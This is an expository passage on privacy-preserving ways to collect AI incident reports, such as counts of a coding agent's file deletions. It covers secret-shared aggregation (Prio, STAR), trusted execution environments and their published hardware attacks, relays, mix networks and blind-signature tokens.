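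Organisations began splitting reports between servers before the standard was finished. During the COVID-19 pandemic, phones using Apple and Google's exposure notifications could send statistics, split using Prio, to two servers. The US National Cancer Institute ran one, and the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, ran the other. ISRG later built a DAP service called Divvi Up, which Mozilla chose in 2023 for measurements in the Firefox browser. These projects show that two independent organisations can run such a system for millions of people, but neither was set up to measure an AI product.

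### Masks that the phones agree among themselves

In secure aggregation, the phones hide their answers from a single server by using random numbers that cancel out in the total. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret number, which one phone adds to its answer and the other subtracts from its own. Take the same three answers, 1, 0 and 1, modulo 97. The first and second phones agree on 40, the first and third on 25, and the second and third on 60.

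- The first phone sends 1 + 40 + 25 = 66.
- The second sends 0 − 40 + 60 = 20.
- The third sends 1 − 25 − 60 = −84, which is 13 modulo 97.

The server adds 66, 20 and 13 and gets 99, which is 2 modulo 97. This method needs no second organisation, but the phones must stay connected. If the third phone drops out before sending, the server has 86, which still contains the masks 25 and 60. So that these masks can be removed, each phone uses Shamir's threshold scheme beforehand to share pieces of its secrets with the others, and a large enough group can rebuild them. A dishonest server could then pretend that the third phone had dropped out, collect its masks and read its answer. The usual protocol therefore gives each phone a second mask, and the other phones help to remove only one of the two.

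This takes several rounds of messages, and a million phones would form about 500 billion pairs, so a large service has to work in smaller groups. Google has used secure aggregation in training some of the language models for its phone keyboard. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2024), by researchers who work or worked at Apple, proposes a Prio design instead, partly because each phone sends a single message and can then go offline.

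Talwar and colleagues' design also hides which phones took part. A random selection of phones report, and the design combines Prio with a service that removes the senders' identities. For typical settings in training models on users' devices, they calculate that hiding the selection strengthens the privacy guarantee by lowering ε from about 100 to about 1. Hiding participation would be useful for rare errors too. The most efficient way to count deletions is to have only the affected phones report, but then receiving a report from a phone reveals that it had a deletion.

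### STAR: text that opens when enough people send it

Sums can tell the developer how many deletions there were, but not that Windows junctions caused them, unless somebody had already put junctions on the list. Davidson, Genereux and colleagues (2021), in *STAR*, describe a system for collecting text that the server can read only after a set number of phones have sent exactly the same text. It works in four steps:

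1. The phone sends its text in disguised form to a "randomness server", which combines it with a secret key and returns the result. The randomness server never sees the text, and every phone with the same text ends up with the same random-looking value.
2. From this value, the phone derives an encryption key, a tag, and one share of the secret behind the key. Phones with the same text get the same key and tag but different shares.
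3. It encrypts the text, with any extra data it wants to attach, and sends the result to the developer's server with the share and the tag.
4. The server groups the reports by tag. When a group reaches the threshold, it combines the shares, recovers the key and decrypts every report in the group. Below the threshold, the shares reveal nothing.

Suppose each phone with a deletion reports a short code for the agent's version, the operation and the cause, and the threshold is 50. If 140 of the 300 reports read "version 7, clean-up, followed a junction" and 70 read "version 7, move, overwrote the target", the developer can read these two codes and their counts. The developer cannot read the other 90 reports, which are spread over dozens of codes, but can see from the tags how many of them match each other.

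This is more informative than a count and could lead an engineer to the fault, but only after 50 people have lost files to it. In STAR, the randomness server changes its key at intervals to protect old reports, so the same text gets a new tag in each period. If the key changed every week and the junction fault affected ten people a week, the developer would never be able to read the reports. The catastrophic conversation would stay unreadable for the same reason. If it did become readable, any attached data would too, because the threshold applies to the code and not to the attachment. A phone that attached the transcript would therefore also reveal the programmer's name.

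The greater problem is that the texts have to be predictable enough to match but not so predictable that the server collecting the reports can guess them. That server can pose as a phone and send the randomness server every code on the list. It then has the tag and key for each code and can open even a report that only one person sent. Davidson and colleagues measured 0.83 milliseconds of work per request at the randomness server, so a list of 100,000 codes would take less than a minute and a half. In STAR, phones fetch their random values in one period and send reports in the next, after the randomness server has changed its key, so the collecting server has to make its guesses before it sees the reports. This does little to stop a developer that wrote the list itself. Limiting requests per device would help more, but Davidson and colleagues accept that STAR cannot protect small sets of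 possible messages.

Poplar1, the second method that Barnes and colleagues specify, finds common texts. Two servers count how many texts begin with a given prefix, then extend the popular prefixes. This reveals a little about the rare texts. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, the threshold for revealing a text is four, and five people enter "United States of America", four "United Kingdom" and three "United Arab Emirates". The servers see twelve entries that begin with "United", so anyone can subtract the nine common ones and learn that there are three others, which should have stayed hidden.

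### Documented and possible uses with AI

The clearest documented use in an AI assistant is in Leo, which is built into the Brave browser. Brave states in its privacy notice that it uses STAR and a related system, Nebula, to learn the broad category of people's queries, their language and the model that answered. For example, it might learn what share of users use Leo for creative writing. Brave's *P3A*, a list of the browser's metrics, gives a threshold of 50 matching reports for each layer of a STAR report. *Nebula* (Shamsabadi, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) adds a differential privacy guarantee to such a threshold.

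Brave's analytics do not hide conversations from Brave, because Leo has to send each prompt to Brave's server to get an answer. Users rely on Brave's promise not to keep the prompts. The same applies to any chatbot that runs on the developer's computers. In the worked case, splitting reports from the public chat app would add little, because the developer already has the conversations. It would add more for a phone app whose model runs on the phone, for a coding agent whose log of deleted files stays on the user's computer, or for a hospital with zero data retention.

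The closest documented parallel to an AI incident report is a report that a website is broken, an example Sahib (2023) gives in *Counting with STAR*, a talk about shipping STAR to millions of Brave users. AI developers could technically count an agent's deletions with Prio3 or collect the causes of those deletions with STAR, but none has publicly described doing either.

### When the servers cooperate

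Anyone who has both of the first phone's shares, 40 and 58, can read its answer. Neither the phone nor an outside auditor who sees only the totals can detect that someone has combined them. So two servers protect the clerk only if their operators have reasons not to cooperate, and a developer that picks and pays the second operator has some influence over it. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest pairs with separate interests, such as an app's developer and the app store. For the hospital's accounts, the developer could run one server and the hospital the other. Both would want to keep the hospital's figures from outsiders, but a clerk who fears her employer might prefer a third party to the hospital.

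Courts can order even honest operators to cooperate. If both servers are in the United States, one judge could demand the shares from both. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh recommend putting the servers in different countries, so that police who seize one get only random numbers. The operators can also delete each share once they have added it to the total. A court could still order them to keep future shares, as Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats, and a foreign operator might obey a similar order from its own courts.

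Two companies may also depend on the same supplier. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that if both servers store unencrypted shares with one cloud provider, the provider can combine them. An eavesdropper could also record both encrypted shares and decrypt them years later. Unless a deployment specifies otherwise, DAP requires support for an encryption method based on X25519, which a large quantum computer could break.

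### Fake phones around a real one

Splitting the answers does not protect the clerk if the attacker already knows every other answer in the batch. As with Clio's minimum group size, an attacker can fill the rest of her batch with fake reports. If 999 fake phones answer no and the total is 1, she answered yes. The Leader can do this especially easily, because in one of DAP's modes it chooses which reports go into a batch. An attacker who controls the network can get the same result by blocking every honest phone except the clerk's.

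The attacker could also compare the totals from two weeks. If only the clerk is missing from the second week and everyone else's answers stay the same, the difference between the totals is her answer.

STAR is also open to the first of these attacks. With a threshold of 50, an attacker who guesses the clerk's code can send it from 49 fake phones and open her report and anything she attached. The usual defences are noise in the published totals and some proof that each phone is genuine. Geoghegan and colleagues do not require such proof, because many apps have no accounts to check against. Any such proof must not let the server link a phone's reports to each other.

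### When one server fails or cheats

With additive sharing, the developer needs every server's sum to compute the total. If server B loses its data or its operator withholds the sum, server A's 28 is useless and the developer loses that week's count. The second operator can therefore block any measurement, and could do so to protect users, for example when a batch is suspiciously small.

A scheme that works without one of the servers would avoid the loss but make collusion easier. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh show that keeping the total correct when some servers misbehave also weakens protection against collusion. With five servers, Prio protects privacy even if four collude. If it also had to produce correct totals despite one faulty server, it could protect privacy against at most three. They chose privacy, so one dishonest server can falsify Prio's result. A developer that runs server A could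 subtract 250 from its total and publish 50 deletions instead of 300, and server B would not detect the change. The design therefore protects users from a dishonest developer better than it protects a regulator who relies on the developer's published figures.

### Reports in people's own words

Prio and secure aggregation add numbers, so they can't meaningfully combine written accounts. STAR can handle text, but only if it matches exactly. It would treat "The agent wiped my scans" and "it deleted the ward's images" as unrelated, though they could describe the same fault. The first victim's account of a new fault also has no match, because nobody else has reported it yet.

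A model on the phone could turn each account into a code from a fixed list before sending it, but the developer would have to write that list before it knew about the faults. An "other" code would at least show when the list no longer covered the faults being reported. If 200 of the 300 deletions were coded "other", the developer would know that something new was happening and would have to ask some of those users what it was.

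## Processing reports in hardware the operator cannot read

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that encrypts a program's memory to hide it from anyone else who controls the machine, including the company that runs it. A language model inside a TEE can read reports in people's own words, recognise that "The agent wiped my scans" and "it deleted the ward's images" describe the same fault, and release only a total. The clerk must then trust the chip's manufacturer and, as attacks published since 2025 show, anyone who can open the server's case, instead of trusting two server operators not to collude.

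### What the chip protects and how it proves it

Cloud companies usually run each customer's software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer managed by a control program called the hypervisor. The hypervisor can normally read all of the virtual machine's memory. Google's system mainly uses SEV-SNP, AMD's version of a TEE. A small separate processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts data as it goes to memory, decrypts it when it returns, and detects tampering. The hypervisor can still switch the virtual machine off. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* that no design can guarantee availability against somebody who controls the power switch.

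A phone also needs to know which program is running in the TEE before it sends anything. Remote attestation provides this in four steps:

1. As the virtual machine loads, the small processor hashes each piece of its starting memory together with the previous hash. Changing one byte anywhere changes the final value, the measurement.
2. The program creates a key pair inside the TEE and requests a report that contains the measurement and a hash of the new public key.
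3. The small processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into that chip at the factory.
4. The phone checks the signature against AMD's certificates, compares the measurement with the one it expects, and checks the hash of the public key. If everything matches, the phone can encrypt data that only that program can read.

The measurement covers what the machine loads at startup, not what it fetches later. It identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is harmless, so a program with a back door still gets a valid attestation report.

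The clerk has to trust AMD not to have built in a back door, to guard its root signing keys, and to write firmware without exploitable flaws. She also has to trust whoever houses the server not to attack it physically. Asad and colleagues note that the same company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the server, so the design treats it as an attacker in the first role and as trustworthy in the second.

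### One recording through Google's system

In October 2025 Google described how it uses TEEs to learn what people do with Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. According to Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, the system takes a subset of transcripts from users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a talk from June 2026, gives the example of a voice note about an insurance claim, with a client's name, policy number and address. Google should learn only that somebody recorded a reminder. The note passes through five steps:

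1. The phone fetches a public key from the key service, a program that runs in a TEE and holds the decryption keys. It also fetches the service's attestation and an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the note. The phone checks that the service's software and the policy both appear in a public log.
2. The phone encrypts the note with a fresh key, encrypts that key with the service's public key, attaches the policy and uploads everything to ordinary storage.
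3. Google's ordinary software, which nobody needs to trust, passes the encrypted note to another TEE. The program there proves its identity to the key service, which releases the key only if the policy lists that program.
4. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, assigns the note to a category. The program then resets the model completely, so that nothing from this note can affect the next one.
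5. Several TEEs add up the categories in parallel. A final one merges the sums, adds the noise that differential privacy (DP) requires, and releases the totals.

This resembles envelope encryption with a customer-managed key, except that a published program takes the place of the customer. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the design, in which the policy is an input to the encryption in step 2. If anyone swaps in a looser policy, the key service can't recover the key.

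The log in step 1 is a transparency log, a public list to which the operator can add entries but from which nobody can remove them unnoticed. Google uses Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit. The log prevents Google from showing auditors one version of the software and giving the clerk's phone another, because her phone rejects anything without a signed proof that it is in the log. Anyone can also compile the published source code and check that it produces the logged measurement. But the log only helps people catch a bad program if somebody reads the code behind each entry. Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could also require an independent auditor's signature, which Google's production system did not do at the time.

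The policy does not fix the question that Gemma answers. Google can change the question often, and could even ask whether a note mentions a particular person, because the noise added for differential privacy would hide a single yes. This protection comes from the policy, since the hardware would also run a program that released whole transcripts.

Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as "user-level" with ε = 1. Cheu and colleagues, describing the same system, treat each upload as a separate unit of privacy. Both descriptions can be true only if each phone uploads once in the period the guarantee covers, and Cheu and colleagues leave that scheduling to the analyst. They plan to put a changing identifier inside the encrypted part of each upload, so that the TEE can group one person's data without showing Google whose it is.

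Tandon reported that, as of June 2026, Google's production systems still ran on ordinary processors, with about 100,000 inputs per batch, so the million conversations in the worked case would need about ten batches. At ε = 1, the noise in the combined count of deletions would have a standard deviation of about 4.5, which is small compared with 300 and probably small compared with a 4-billion-parameter model's errors.

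Google's system also partly solves the problem of the fixed list, because it can count labels that nobody chose in advance and release those that enough uploads share. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the settings in one of Eichner and colleagues' examples, a standard method would release a label once its noisy count passed about 19. If the model labelled 140 of the deletions "followed a Windows junction", the developer would learn the cause without having thought of junctions beforehand. The developer still could not read any of the 140 conversations, and the limit that DP places on alarms would still hide the catastrophic one.

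### Policies, budgets and an untrusted clock

The guarantee of ε = 1 fails if the operator can repeat the analysis, because averaging the results reduces the fresh noise added in each run. If the program reused the same noise instead, the operator could run it once with the clerk's upload and once without, then subtract one result from the other to find the upload's effect. The key service therefore has to limit how often programs use an upload, as well as which programs use it.

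An access policy has three levels. The top level names the permitted analyses, the next lists the permitted versions of each, and the lowest gives the exact programs for one version, in order, with settings such as ε and δ and the number of times an upload may contribute to a result. Because a policy can list several versions, Google can release a new version without replacing every phone's policy on the same day. The phone checks only the key service, which checks all the other programs, so the machines that will process the upload don't have to exist when the phone sends it.

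The key service records which data has used up its privacy budget, often as a short rule such as "all data before 2025-01-01 has no remaining budget". It keeps this record in the same database as the decryption keys. The database exists only in the memory of several TEEs, which use the Raft protocol to agree on every change so that the system survives if one crashes. If Google restarted them all to clear the record, it would also destroy the keys, so it could not decrypt the uploads to analyse them a second time.

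An analysis can run before the key service records the use, but the final result stays encrypted until the service has recorded it and released the key. If the policy allows one use and the operator starts ten copies of the analysis, nine of the results should stay unreadable. The service protects its record of uses from tampering but doesn't keep it secret.

When an upload key expires, the key service erases it from memory, which effectively deletes the uploads it protected by making every copy unreadable, including backups. The service won't release an input key that expires before the output keys, so intermediate results can't outlive the original data.

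But a TEE has no reliable clock, and the operator sets the time on the machine. The service therefore records the latest time it has seen, which can only move forward, and uses that record to set start and expiry dates for new keys. If the operator sets the clock far back, new keys have already expired when phones receive them. If the operator sets it far ahead, new keys are not valid yet, and the service erases old data early. In both cases the phones stop uploading, so an operator who wants new data has a reason to keep the clock accurate.

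An operator who no longer wants new data could keep old data from expiring by stopping the service's clock. Suppose phones upload on 1 March under a key that expires on 8 March, and the operator stops the clock on 2 March. New uploads would soon stop, but the old key would never expire. Cheu and colleagues therefore describe deletion times as enforced on a "best-effort" basis and not verifiable from outside. Stopping the clock gives nobody direct access, because the service still releases the key only to approved programs within their budget, but the transcripts stay exposed to anyone who later breaks the hardware. A court that ordered a company to preserve everything, as Judge Wang did with OpenAI, might also require it to stop the clock.

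### Ninety-nine fake records around a real one

Differential privacy needs a cap on how much one upload can add to the totals. If the cap is too low, the totals come out too small, and if it is too high, the noise is larger than necessary. Analysts can't look at the data to choose a good cap, so Google's system sets it at an estimate of the 83rd percentile of what uploads contribute.

An ordinary percentile looks like a harmless statistic about a crowd, but Cheu and colleagues show how an attacker could use it to learn one person's answer. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether the clerk's upload falls only into the category "normal" or also into "embarrassing". The attacker puts it in a batch with 82 fake uploads that fall into one category and 17 that fall into two. The program sorts the 100 uploads by number of categories:

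| Position in the sorted list | Who wrote the upload | Number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 82 | The attacker | 1 |
| 83 | The clerk | 1 or 2 |
| 84 to 100 | The attacker | 2 |

The 83rd percentile is the clerk's own number, so if the system reports a cap of 2, her upload was in the "embarrassing" category. Keeping the cap secret doesn't solve the problem, because the noise in the published totals grows with the cap. An attacker who knows the other 99 uploads can subtract them and judge from what remains which cap the system used.

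The tuning step therefore has to be differentially private as well. The program sets aside a random sample of uploads and tries larger and larger caps. For each cap, it counts the uploads that stay below it, adds noise to the count, and stops when the noisy count passes a target that also has noise added. At ε = 1, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of nearly 6, so moving one upload across the cap makes little difference. The sampled uploads are left out of the final totals, so each upload is used only once and the overall guarantee stays at ε = 1. By Cheu and colleagues' formulas, tuning one cap at ε = 1 takes about 5,000 uploads, which would use up 0.5% of the developer's million conversations and one or two of the 300 deletions.

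### Services that answer requests in protected hardware

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute use protected hardware to answer a person's request on a server without letting the company read the request, rather than to process reports. A developer can learn from such a service only through the telemetry that leaves it.

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promises to discard a user's data when the session ends and to block everything, including monitoring data, logs and crash records, from leaving by default. Where a product needs usage figures, the service uses the same kind of analytics as Recorder, so Google sees only anonymous statistics. Apple designed its service so that only logs and measurements it has specified in advance can leave a server, and Meta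 allows out a limited set of reliability logs.

With telemetry like this, a developer could count deletions if it had decided to beforehand, but its engineers could not read any of the 300 conversations. Nobody could go back and read the catastrophic conversation either. Any check for dangerous requests has to run inside the protected hardware while the model is answering, and the designers have to decide in advance what the check may report.

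The three services also differ in who makes the hardware. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the operator are independent and do not collude. Meta uses chips from AMD and Nvidia, but Apple designs its own. Google combines AMD processors with its own AI chips. An internal Google service checks the attestation of its servers, relying on a Google security chip called Titan. A server that passes receives a secret key, and the phone checks only that the server has this key. At launch, Google had commissioned an outside audit and published hashes of its programs, but outsiders could not yet inspect the attestation evidence. If the operator also makes the chips, the design still protects users from thieves and curious employees, but it offers less protection from the company as a whole.

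### Attacks with a cheap device and a screwdriver

Server chips encrypt memory so that the same data at the same location produces the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). Someone who can watch the traffic between the processor and the memory can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. In 2025 two groups of researchers published three attacks that exploit physical access to the memory. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

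The first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the cost of the devices at $50 to $1,000, and KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, puts the cost of the Battering RAM device at under €50. TEE.fail, published on 28 October, extended the method to DDR5, which the newest servers use. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

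| Attack | Equipment | Access the attacker needs | Affected hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Up to about $1,000 | Physical | Intel servers with DDR4 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Physical, to the motherboard | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Physical, and control of the operating system | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5, and through them Nvidia's AI chips |
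| Fabricked (2026) | None | Control of the host's software | AMD servers |
| Extraction of AMD's root secret (2026) | None | Control of the host's software and firmware | AMD's first SEV-SNP generation |

The most damaging result of TEE.fail was the theft of attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues extracted one from a fully updated Intel machine with fully trusted status. They could then sign reports stating that an unprotected program was running in a TEE. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer. If an operator could extract attestation keys from the chips behind a system like Google's, it could run a fake key service that reported the correct measurement. The clerk's phone would accept the fake service's public key, and the operator could read her upload. The transparency log would not reveal the forgery, because the forged report would name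 a program that is in the log.

AMD does not plan to fix this because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel told the researchers that an update to existing chips could not change how they encrypt memory, so a repair needs new hardware. However, in December 2025 AMD released a fix for another physical attack that it still considered outside its threat model, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

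The makers' best argument is that servers stand in guarded buildings. *TEE Anchor* accepts that machines in a cloud provider's data centre resist these attacks better, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. An outside thief would have to get past the guards, open the server and control its operating system. But the guards protect the clerk much less against the operator, who employs them. Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks because they required "a very high degree of sophistication". That was a reasonable judgement in 2024 but is hard to defend now that hobbyists can build the equipment. Google has acknowledged the change in a slide from Tandon's talk, which marks the confidentiality of TEEs with an asterisk and the note "With known attacks on current hardware".

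TEEs still make abuse much harder. Without them, an employee may need only a password to read stored chats. This attack takes tools, access to the machine and probably the silence of several colleagues. A company could still carry it out as a matter of policy, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

### Attacks through software

The attacks of 2026 need no physical access, so a guarded building does not stop them. Fabricked exploits the way AMD's processors route data while they start up. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack gives a malicious host full access to the protected memory and lets it forge attestation reports, with a success rate of 100%. The hardware is meant to keep out the operator, who controls the host, so a flaw like this defeats its purpose until the operator installs a fix.

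Attestation can help enforce such fixes. After researchers reported a flaw in how AMD's processors check the signatures on their internal updates, AMD issued a fix and told customers that a virtual machine can confirm from its attestation report that the fix is in place. A phone or a key service can then refuse any machine that lacks it. The key that signs these reports depends on the firmware version, so a key stolen from an old version should not let anyone impersonate a newer one.

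In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) broke this protection on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP. Using only software, they extracted the root secret from which the chip derives its signing keys for every firmware version. Whoever has it can sign a report for firmware that the machine isn't running, including versions AMD has not released. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed, and according to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, firmware has blocked that first step since 2021. This does not protect anyone who distrusts the operator, because the operator can reinstall the old firmware, extract the secret and then present the machine as up to date. The finding does not cover later generations, so a cautious key service could reject Milan chips.

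### Side channels and signing keys

An operator may learn something without breaking any encryption. Cheu and colleagues list three side channels that their system does not yet close: the length of the encrypted data, the time a program takes, and the pattern in which it reads memory. The length alone distinguishes a ten-word reminder from an hour-long consultation. The operator also decides which uploads to process and when, so it could run the clerk's upload by itself and measure how long the model takes. DP does not prevent these leaks, because it limits only what the published totals reveal.

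Programmers can reduce these leaks by padding every upload to the same length and writing programs whose running time doesn't depend on the data, though this wastes storage and computing. Memory patterns are harder to hide. The tool TDXRay traces them in Intel's TEEs down to small blocks of memory. AMD's *TDXRay* classes such techniques as known and out of scope, and leaves the defence to software developers.

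The operator can also distort the totals without reading the uploads. It cannot alter an upload, but it can drop uploads before they reach a TEE or add fake ones. A developer that wanted to report fewer than 300 deletions to a regulator could discard some of the uploads, and the attestation would still correctly show that the approved program had counted the rest.

These protections all depend on the chip makers' signing keys. AMD's root key certifies the keys of each chip family, which in turn certify individual chips. A thief who stole the root key, or a government that forced AMD to use it, could certify a nonexistent chip and run any program under its identity. AMD's attestation signatures also use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Asad and colleagues describe the arrangement as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. This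 works well for a hospital worried about its cloud provider's staff, but less well for one worried about the authorities in the chip maker's country.

Eichner and colleagues want to combine TEEs with secret sharing, so that an attacker would have to break the hardware and also persuade independent operators to pool their data. This looks practical for the totals, because each phone could split its numbers between TEEs from different makers in different buildings. Splitting the data is much harder for classification, the step that makes TEEs attractive, because a model normally needs all of the clerk's free-text account in one place.

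## Reports that cannot be traced to their sender

To fix a new fault, an engineer usually has to read someone's full account of it, so the remaining way to protect the clerk is to hide that she wrote it. Encryption doesn't hide this. The safety team's server still receives the report from the hospital's internet address, and the hospital's network log shows that her computer contacted the AI company at that minute. Anyone with both records can link her to the report without decrypting it.

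### Relays

Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard since January 2024, separates the sender's address from the content by putting a second company in the middle. As Thomson and Wood, in *Oblivious HTTP*, describe it, a report travels in four steps:

1. The clerk's app encrypts the report with the public key of the developer's "gateway", using a fresh secret for each message.
2. It sends the result to a relay, which a different company runs.
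3. The relay forwards the sealed report from its own address, without adding anything that identifies her.
4. The gateway decrypts the report and sends an encrypted reply back through the relay.

The relay's operator knows that the clerk's computer sent something to the developer but can't read it. The developer can read it but sees only the relay's address, and can't tell that two reports came from the same clerk unless their content connects them. Thomson and Wood suggest the protocol for "moderately sensitive" telemetry and say it is simpler and uses fewer resources than Prio, though it is weaker. According to PrivacyTools, a privacy wiki, Google hired Fastly in 2023 to run a relay for its advertising technology, and Apple uses the protocol for a visual search feature.

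The clerk loses this protection if the relay's operator shares its records with the developer, or if the app attaches a login or a cookie to the report. A dishonest developer could give her a public key that nobody else has and recognise her reports by it, so apps need a way to check that everyone gets the same key. If the hospital has its own relay, the developer knows that every report from that relay comes from the hospital, which narrows the possible senders from a million users to perhaps 2,000 staff.

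The standard's guarantee does not cover timing or message size. In the worked case, 300 deletion reports arrive each week, or one every 34 minutes on average. If the relay forwards each report immediately, and the hospital's log shows the clerk's computer contacting the relay at 14:02, the report that reached the developer at 14:02 is almost certainly hers. To mix it with about 50 others, the relay would have to hold it for 28 hours. Size can also identify her, since a report with a long transcript attached is much larger than a routine usage message.

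A more thorough fix is for every copy of the app to send one message of the same size each week, at a random time, with most messages containing no report. Anyone reading the hospital's log would then learn only that the clerk has the app. At 100 kilobytes per message, a million users would send 100 gigabytes a week, which is cheap for a large company.

Some employers decrypt and inspect traffic leaving their network. Thomson and Wood warn that Oblivious HTTP might not work on such a network, and that an app might switch it off to allow inspection. The clerk's app should at least tell her when this happens.

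### Mix networks

With a relay, one dishonest company can expose the sender. A mix network passes each message through several servers run by different operators. The sender wraps the message in layers of encryption, and each server removes one, so the message looks different when it leaves. The servers also hold messages for a while so an observer can't match incoming to outgoing messages by their order. According to *OmniSphinx* (2026), this keeps the sender anonymous even if an attacker watches the whole network and interferes with it, as long as one server on the path is honest.

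Delaying a report helps hide its sender only if other messages are waiting at the same time. On average, a server holds as many messages as arrive during one delay, so a network that carried only the 300 deletion reports and delayed each by an hour would hold about two at a time. The reports therefore have to share a network with a lot of other traffic. *Quantifying Mix Network Privacy Erosion with Generative Models* (2025) points out that a single server would mix the traffic best, because all the messages would be in one place. Real networks spread the traffic over many servers so that they can grow and survive failures, which makes the mixing less thorough.

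Nym and HOPR are two mix networks in operation. According to *Are we collaborative yet?* (2026), Nym's short delays probably give too little protection against the most sophisticated attackers, and newer attacks follow the pattern of a whole stream of messages. An incident report can usually wait a day, so it can be delayed much longer than a chat message, and because it is a single message, it gives such attacks little to follow. *Provable Mixing Properties of Parallel Mixnets Revisited* (Ingo, Druschel and Garg, 2026) proves that networks with many servers working side by side can hide senders strongly even without dummy messages, and calculates how much delay and bandwidth this takes.

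A mix network doesn't hide that somebody is using it. If the clerk's computer is the only one in the hospital that connects to Nym, and a report about the hospital then reaches the developer, her employer has an obvious suspect.

### Signing a token without seeing it

If the developer can't tell who sent a report, anyone can send a thousand false reports of deletions through the relay. The developer therefore needs proof that each sender is a real customer, which a blind signature provides. The developer signs a token for a logged-in customer without seeing the token, and so can't recognise it when it later arrives with a report. David Chaum invented the method for untraceable payments, and *RSA Blind Signatures*, by Denis, Jacobs and Wood, specifies a modern version.

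Like secret sharing, the method works with remainders. In this example the modulus is 33, the developer's public key is the power 3, and its private key is the power 7.

1. The clerk's app picks a random token, 5, and a random blinding factor, 2.
2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 7 modulo 33, and sends the 7 while she is logged in.
3. The developer checks that her account is genuine and signs by calculating 7⁷, which is 28 modulo 33. It returns the 28.
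4. The app removes the blinding factor by dividing by 2. Modulo 33 this means multiplying by 17, because 2 × 17 = 34, which is 1. The result is 28 × 17 = 476, or 14.
5. Days later, the app sends 5 and 14 through the relay with her report. The developer checks that 14³ = 2,744 is 5 modulo 33, so the signature is valid.

The division works because the developer's private power undoes the 3 in 2³ and leaves a factor of 2. The developer saw 7 and 28 when it signed, and later sees 5 and 14. It can't link the two pairs, because the 7 could equally have come from a token of 13 with a blinding factor of 4. Denis and colleagues state that the signer learns nothing about the message. Even a quantum computer could not trace old tokens, although it could forge new ones. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. They also hash the token first, because otherwise anyone could multiply two valid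 tokens to make a third.

Privacy Pass is a set of internet protocols built around such tokens. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) divides the work between an attester, which checks the customer, an issuer, which signs the token, and an origin, which accepts it. In the example, the developer does all three jobs. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* advises against checks that identify the customer, such as an account login, in that arrangement, because one company could then match the two halves by time or address. Having a separate company check the login is safer. Persona's *Blind RSA* documentation gives the same reason for blinding tokens. Persona issues the tokens and knows which platform is asking for one, so without blinding it could recognise the token when someone used it.

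Timing can also help identify the sender. If the clerk's app fetches a token only when she files a report, the sender must be one of the few people whose apps requested a token at about that time. The app should instead fetch a token every Monday, as every other copy does, and keep it until she needs it.

A dishonest issuer can also mark people's tokens to identify them. It could sign the clerk's tokens with a special key or, in versions that let tokens carry extra data, set a bit to 1 for her and 0 for everyone else. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood stress that the protection is limited by the size of the group a person is hidden in. The same protocol might hide someone among 2³² people (about 4.3 billion) or among two.

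Tokens limit flooding but don't prevent it. If each account gets one token per week, an attacker with 3,000 fake accounts can send 3,000 false reports, and other customers could give the attacker their tokens. A valid token shows only that some customer sent the report, so the developer needs separate proof that the deletion happened.

### Credentials with a fixed number of uses

Each ordinary token works once, so a developer that allowed five reports per person per week would have to sign 260 million tokens a year for a million users, and nearly all of them would go unused. The IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ARC* (2026), a draft standard, replaces these tokens with one Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), which the app can present a fixed number of times in each context, such as each week. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*,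 designed the credential so that nobody can link one use to another or to when the developer issued it.

The credential contains a secret that the developer never sees. For each report, the app picks a number from 1 to 5 that it has not used that week and calculates a tag from the secret, the week and the number. It also attaches a proof that it made the tag from a valid credential and an allowed number, and this proof reveals nothing about the secret. Tags from different numbers look unrelated. If the app reuses a number in the same week, it produces the same tag and the developer rejects the second report, so each credential allows at most five reports a week.

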